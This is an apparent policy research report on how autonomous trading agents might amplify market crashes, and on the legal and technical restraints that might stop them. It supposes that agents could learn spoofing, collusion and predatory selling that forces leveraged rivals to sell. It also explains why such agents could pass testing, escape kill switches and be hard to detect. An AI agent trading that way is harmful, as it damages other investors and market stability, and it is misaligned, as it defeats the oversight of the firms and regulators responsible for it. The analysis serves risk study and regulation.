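If an autonomous agent made a crash worse, most outsiders would see only anonymous orders and prices. Clark-Joseph needed confidential regulatory records to link orders to accounts, and could not publish results for groups of fewer than eight. Van Kervel and Menkveld could identify the fast firms in Sweden because the exchange required firms to disclose their names. From March 2014, firms could choose to hide their names, and many high-frequency firms did.

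A regulator can see more, but an account doesn't always correspond to one program. One firm may use several accounts, and several programs and people may share an account. An agent may also sell through one broker and hold the options that make the sale worthwhile at another, perhaps in a different country.

Traders can also place the same order for different reasons. After a 4% fall in a share, the option seller in the earlier example has to sell £20 million of shares to stay hedged. A predatory agent might sell the same amount at the same moment to push a rival towards its limit. Their full positions would help to tell them apart, because the option seller is losing money on the fall and the predator expects to gain from it. But full positions don't always establish why someone traded. The Indian regulator had detailed records of both the shares and the options, and Jane Street still disputed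 what the trades were for.

Researchers would also have to estimate what would have happened without the agent. Van Kervel and Menkveld could compare thousands of large orders with similar periods in which their investors weren't trading, but there haven't been thousands of crises. Suppose the fall in prices varies from one crisis to another with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and an agent makes prices fall half a percentage point further in each crisis. Even if researchers knew exactly how far prices would fall on average without the agent, they would need about 64 crises for its effect to be two standard errors from zero.

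Orders don't show whether a strategy was learned, either. A person could write a rule to sell whenever a rival approaches its borrowing limit, and an agent could learn a policy that produces the same trades. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the version of the policy that was running on the day and the firm's records of how it trained the agent, including the reward, the simulated market and the data. A firm may retrain its agent many times a year, so that version may have been replaced long before anyone investigates. Sarao was charged almost five years after the crash.

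## How much autonomy trading systems have today and what restrains them

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), is the best recent source on how much freedom firms give AI agents. The regulators heard from 196 firms, and 105 of them completed a longer version with detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports these results for the 105:

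| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act alone, except where a person must approve | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several kinds of agent. None of the four figures is about trading, and the most common agents help with office work and coding. The survey question closest to trading covered sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. No more than 9% of firms used agents for such tasks or planned to within a year, so at most nine of the 105 firms had or expected to have agents that execute trades.

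The survey results are reassuring, but they could miss the firms that matter most. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the results describe the firms that took part and not the whole sector. The survey also counts each firm once, however much it trades. In Clark-Joseph's data, 30 accounts took part in almost half of all trading in S&P 500 futures, so a single autonomous market maker could matter a great deal while adding only one percentage point to the survey. A firm that trains a trading system by reinforcement learning also may not think of it as an "AI agent", a term people now mostly use for systems built on language models.

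JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater say they do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). This probably means that people still choose what to buy and how much, not that they approve every order, because large firms have long used software to split orders and choose when to send them. If so, software could still learn to place misleading orders while carrying out a trade, but it could not decide to build a large position and push a rival towards its borrowing limit.

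Other surveys give much higher figures for autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys define autonomy differently, since an agent that pays approved invoices is autonomous in one sense. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had moved agents beyond the pilot stage, but it doesn't report how many of those agents trade.

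### What has changed since 2025

In April 2025, the Bank of England found no widespread use of autonomous trading models and attributed this to scarce data and the unpredictability of neural networks. Trading firms were still interested. The Bank cited International Monetary Fund research showing that over half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms related to AI.

In June 2026, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Scarce data is now less of an obstacle, because a firm can buy a language model that already contains a good deal of information about markets and crises. Unpredictability is still a problem. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three meetings the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants said that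 they usually check a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs, and that this would not work for increasingly complex AI. They also doubted that a person could remain involved in every decision. They suggested putting more effort into testing what these systems do and limiting the consequences.

Firms seem better at checking AI before they start using it than afterwards. In the 2026 survey, 94% had company-wide AI policies, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. This gap matters for trading agents because, as Hall argued in 2024, an incentive to amplify shocks may have no visible effect until a shock arrives. Firms also know less about software they buy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves,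 compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers.

### What officials are worried about

Most official statements in 2026 are about agents that behave alike. Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. Barr (2026), in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, worried about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports. In both cases, the agents might all be trying to avoid losses and might all be worse off after a crash.

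Encouraging firms to use a wider variety of models would not prevent deliberate exploitation, because it takes only one agent. Barr listed it separately, and according to CNA, he said regulators need to guard against collusion, manipulation and trading strategies that cause significant volatility.

Breeden added that the danger would be greater if agents' objectives drifted from their original goals or from public policy. But an agent trained to make money could learn to exploit a rival, for instance by triggering a forced sale, without any change in its goal. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee likewise said in November 2026 that harm could arise even if each system pursued its intended objective. The Committee also judged that firms still made limited use of agents in the functions most important to the financial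 system.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech called *Principals and Agents*. He said trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). He compared this to the much older problem of delegating work to someone with different aims. Legal 500 notes that he stressed governance and accountability and did not call for new regulations.

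These are the opinions of well-informed people, and none of them has reported finding an agent that learned to cause stress in a real market. The November Bank of England stability report says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, but it discusses those incidents mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk. In a Federal Reserve survey that month, 87% of market contacts named AI as an important risk to the financial system. They pointed to cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing earnings at AI companies, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people fear predatory trading agents.

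Officials also disagree about whether existing rules are enough. Breeden said regulators did not design them with autonomous agents in mind, and CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible change in the Bank's approach. The FCA told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI.

### Market-abuse law

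The law restrains some kinds of manipulation more clearly than others. In Britain and the European Union, a regulator can fine a firm whose orders give a false or misleading signal, or push a price to an artificial level, without proving intent. The rules specifically cover algorithmic strategies that send a misleading signal by starting or worsening a price trend. A firm using a spoofing agent like Byrd's could therefore be fined even if the agent's designers didn't know what it had learned.

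Criminal cases usually require proof of intent. A British prosecutor who accuses someone of creating a misleading impression has to prove that the person meant to create it. The American definition of spoofing also depends on intent, and another American law forbids moving a share price in order to induce other people to trade. That law seems to cover an agent that pushes a price down to make a fund sell, but the prosecutor would have to show that somebody had that purpose, and the agent's designers may have asked only for profit.

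*Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, 2021) argues that opaque trading systems can undermine laws that depend on intent and causation. If a system manipulates the market, its designer can sometimes truthfully say they neither planned nor foresaw it. The firm might still be liable for poor controls, and the British regulator acted against Citigroup on those grounds.

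The harder case is an agent that sells openly into a rival's weakness. Suppose a share has fallen to £99.20 on bad news and a fund must sell 200,000 shares if it reaches £99. The agent sells 20,000 shares, the fund sells, and the agent buys its shares back. The agent has made no false statement and was willing to complete every order it placed. A short seller who thought the news was worse than others realised would have placed the same orders, as would many firms that were just hedging. The regulator could argue that the resulting price was artificial, but the fund's sale was also a genuine trade.

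The law is therefore weakest where this trade is most profitable, when a rival is close to its limit during a shock. On a quiet day, the agent would need to sell far more shares with no news to explain the sale, so a regulator would have more reason to question it. If the firm knew about the limit because the fund's broker had passed on confidential details of the fund's orders, trading on them could be illegal even if the sale itself was not manipulative.

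Even a clear law restrains an agent only if it affects the agent's training or the people who run it. If each illegal trade gained £200,000 and regulators caught one in twenty, the fine would have to exceed £4 million to make such trades unprofitable. Even then, it would have practically no effect on an agent that discounts rewards by 1% a minute, because it would arrive years later. The agent's designers would have to turn the fine into an immediate penalty in the simulator. They have good reason to, since they can lose their jobs or their licence. In October 2026, the FCA and three other regulators said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. They were writing about personal agents, such as those that shop for people, but a trading firm should expect to be held responsible too.

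There is no good evidence on whether these laws deter learning agents. The well-known cases, including Sarao's, involve strategies that people devised.

### Testing and kill switches

European rules that took effect in 2018, and that Britain kept when it left the EU, require firms to test trading algorithms before using them. The tests must check that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working when markets are under stress. Firms must also monitor their algorithms in real time and be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, a control often called a kill switch.

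An agent that profits from forced sales could easily pass some of these tests because they check for other problems. One checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice as many messages as in their busiest period over the previous six months. A test on recorded prices would not reveal the agent's behaviour either. To see it, the firm would need a simulated market that includes a leveraged fund close to its limit.

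Knight Capital's trading failure in August 2012 shows why kill switches are useful and how they can fail. A faulty software update made the American firm's system send millions of unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff did not identify the problem quickly enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

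Knight's staff at least had a large and growing loss to alert them. An agent that exploits a rival would be making money, and its orders might look ordinary. To stop it, someone would have to switch off a profitable system during a crisis, when many firms that have done nothing wrong are also making higher profits.

Switching off an agent can also do harm. If the agent is a market maker, its buy orders disappear when it stops. During the flash crash of 2010, many firms' automated systems paused because prices were moving so violently, which left fewer orders for others to trade against. Breeden has suggested considering a market-wide switch, but it would be even harder to use selectively because regulators can't easily tell which orders come from a learning agent.

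The FCA has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. This could help if firms treat it as a near miss when a limit stops an agent from pushing a price too far, but they won't report behaviour they don't recognise.

### Limits on losses and positions

A loss limit protects the firm better than it protects the market. In the earlier example, an agent sells 100,000 shares at an average of £99.50 and pushes the price from £100 to £99. At the latest price, its position shows a profit of £50,000, so a loss limit would not stop the agent while it is pushing the price down.

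The loss limit takes effect only if the trade fails. Suppose no forced sale follows, and bargain hunters bring the price back to £100. The agent's position shows a loss of £50,000. If that is its limit, it has to buy back 100,000 shares, which pushes the price to £101 and doubles its loss to £100,000. The limit has made the agent a forced buyer, which another agent could exploit.

Position limits work better against an agent that tries to start a price move than against one that adds to a move already under way. An agent that can sell at most 50,000 shares can't push the price down £1 on its own to reach a rival's limit. But if bad news has already brought the price within 20p of that limit, the agent needs to sell only 20,000 shares. Several firms' sales can also combine to move the price further than any one firm could alone, even if each stays within its own position limit.

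A limit on the second position can be more effective. Take the agent that has sold futures and pushes the share price down just before settlement. If it pushes the price by *x* pounds, its gain is the number of shares covered by the futures times *x*, and the round trip costs £100,000 × *x*². The best push and the profit from it are:

| Shares covered by the futures | Most profitable push | Profit |
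|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | £2.50 | £625,000 |
| 250,000 | £1.25 | £156,250 |
| 100,000 | £0.50 | £25,000 |

Halving the futures position halves the push and removes three-quarters of the profit, assuming the share price recovers fully before the agent buys back.

India's securities regulator took a similar step after its case against Jane Street, limiting each firm's net position in index options during the trading day to the equivalent of 50 billion rupees. It alleged that Jane Street had held a position more than six times as large in January 2024. The limit should make the alleged trade much less profitable, although a firm could try to spread its position across several accounts or countries. The limit would not prevent predatory trading by an agent that holds no options.

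Capital rules require banks to fund part of their trading with shareholders' money. This makes large positions more expensive and helps the bank survive a mistake, but the rules don't distinguish between a bank that buys during a crash and one that sells to make it worse.

### Trading halts

Exchanges can stop trading when prices move too far. The best-known success is the five-second pause during the flash crash. American exchanges now also pause individual shares after sharp moves, and stop the whole share market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day. The market paused four times in March 2020, each time after a 7% fall, and the fall never reached 13%. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the pauses.

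Halts can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in hundreds of shares and funds. Traders then struggled to value funds because some of the shares those funds owned weren't trading. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits twice in the first four days. The second time, it closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities dropped the system. Many observers blamed investors who rushed to sell before the market closed.

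A trading halt removes some of a predatory agent's speed advantage. An agent that sold first may be unable to buy back during its rival's forced sale. The halt also gives the rival time to find cash and buyers time to notice that the shares are cheap. Resuming with an auction would further weaken the incentive to prey, as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. But a halt doesn't stop a lender from demanding more margin, so the rival may still have to sell when the market reopens.

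Trading halts offer little help with government bonds, because most trade through dealers and no central exchange could stop all trading at once. The British gilt crisis of 2022 lasted for days and ended only when the Bank of England bought bonds.

### Limits on rivals' leverage

The most direct restraint on predatory agents may be to reduce the number of firms that can be forced to sell, because those are the firms the agents exploit. This works without any knowledge of how the agents make decisions, and it helps equally when agents are only copying one another.

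The most important factor is how far a fund is from its lender's limit. The fund in the first example had £10 million of its own money and was already at its limit of ten times that, so a 3% fall in prices forced it to sell. If it held only £50 million of bonds, the same fall would cost it £1.5 million. Its remaining £8.5 million could support £85 million of bonds, so it would not have to sell. Prices would have to fall by about 11% before it did.

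Britain took this approach after the gilt crisis. In 2023, the Financial Policy Committee said that pension funds using borrowed money to buy gilts should be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 percentage points. The pension fund in the earlier example had £100 million of its own money and held £300 million of bonds, which lost about 15% of their value for each percentage point rise in yields. A 2.5-point rise would cost it £112.5 million, more than all its own money. To meet the standard, it could hold at most about £267 million of bonds, and in practice it would need to hold fewer.

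In November 2026, the Bank of England reported that government bond yields had reached their highest levels for almost two decades in several advanced economies. Gilts still traded normally, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed within its historical range. The new standard may have helped, but yields rose mainly because investors expected higher interest rates, and there was no sudden shock like that of September 2022. This is some of the best evidence that any of these restraints work, but it is indirect.

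The Bank of England reported in July 2026 that hedge funds' leverage in share markets had risen significantly and that leveraged exchange-traded funds had grown rapidly. In November it said that hedge fund leverage was still high by historical standards. Many of these funds are based abroad, so British regulators can influence them mainly through the banks that lend to them. In 2025 the Bank asked for views on minimum haircuts for loans against gilts. With the same capital, a fund could hold half as many gilts at a 4% minimum haircut as at 2%, and its lender would have less need to raise the haircut in a crisis.

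The objection to limiting leverage is that hedge funds borrowing to buy bonds help keep prices in line in normal times, and a fund with spare borrowing capacity earns less than one that uses all of it. Regulators would have to accept a slightly less liquid market on most days in return for a safer one in a crisis.

### Rules built into training

A firm can also try to make its agent avoid certain behaviour. Byrd's attempt to train an agent not to spoof greatly reduced the damage, but it relied on a detector trained on thousands of examples of spoofing. Nobody has a comparable collection of cases in which traders deliberately triggered forced sales, partly because investigators struggle to distinguish these from ordinary sales.

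Without a detector, the designer could charge the agent a penalty whenever it moves the price. But in the case where the rival's limit was 20p away, the agent gained £40,000 by selling 20,000 shares. A penalty large enough to cancel that gain would also apply to every legitimate order of the same size. Such orders would normally lose only about £2,000 by moving the price, so the penalty would make the agent useless for ordinary trading.

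Breeden suggested that agents' objectives could include public policy goals. Such a goal is easy to specify if a firm can measure it, such as keeping orders in the market during a crash, but "don't make a crisis worse" is much harder to specify. A firm that adopted these goals voluntarily would bear the cost while its competitors kept the profit. A cheaper precaution is to leave the value of options held elsewhere out of the agent's reward. No published experiment has tested whether any of these measures would stop an agent from amplifying a crisis.

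### Stress tests that look for winners

Regulators usually use stress tests to find firms that would lose too much money in a shock. An agent that profits from shocks would do very well on such a test. To find it, regulators would have to look at the firms that make money and examine how their agents affected prices.

For example, a regulator could simulate a 3% fall in bond prices in a market with several leveraged funds, with and without a particular agent. If prices fell by 3.5% without the agent and 5% with it, the agent made the fall worse. The regulator could then remove the agent's options from its reward, retrain it and repeat the test. If prices fell by only 3.6%, the options were probably why the agent had made the fall worse.

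Breeden said the Bank already had experience with multi-round stress simulations, in which firms learn what the others have done and respond. Those exercises study people's decisions. Project Logos is extending them to language models, but its main focus so far is herding. No regulator has published a test designed to find agents that profit by making a shock worse.

Such a test would also require access to the agent itself, and firms guard their trading software closely. The simulated rivals would need realistic borrowing limits. A firm that retrains its agent every month would need to repeat the test each time.
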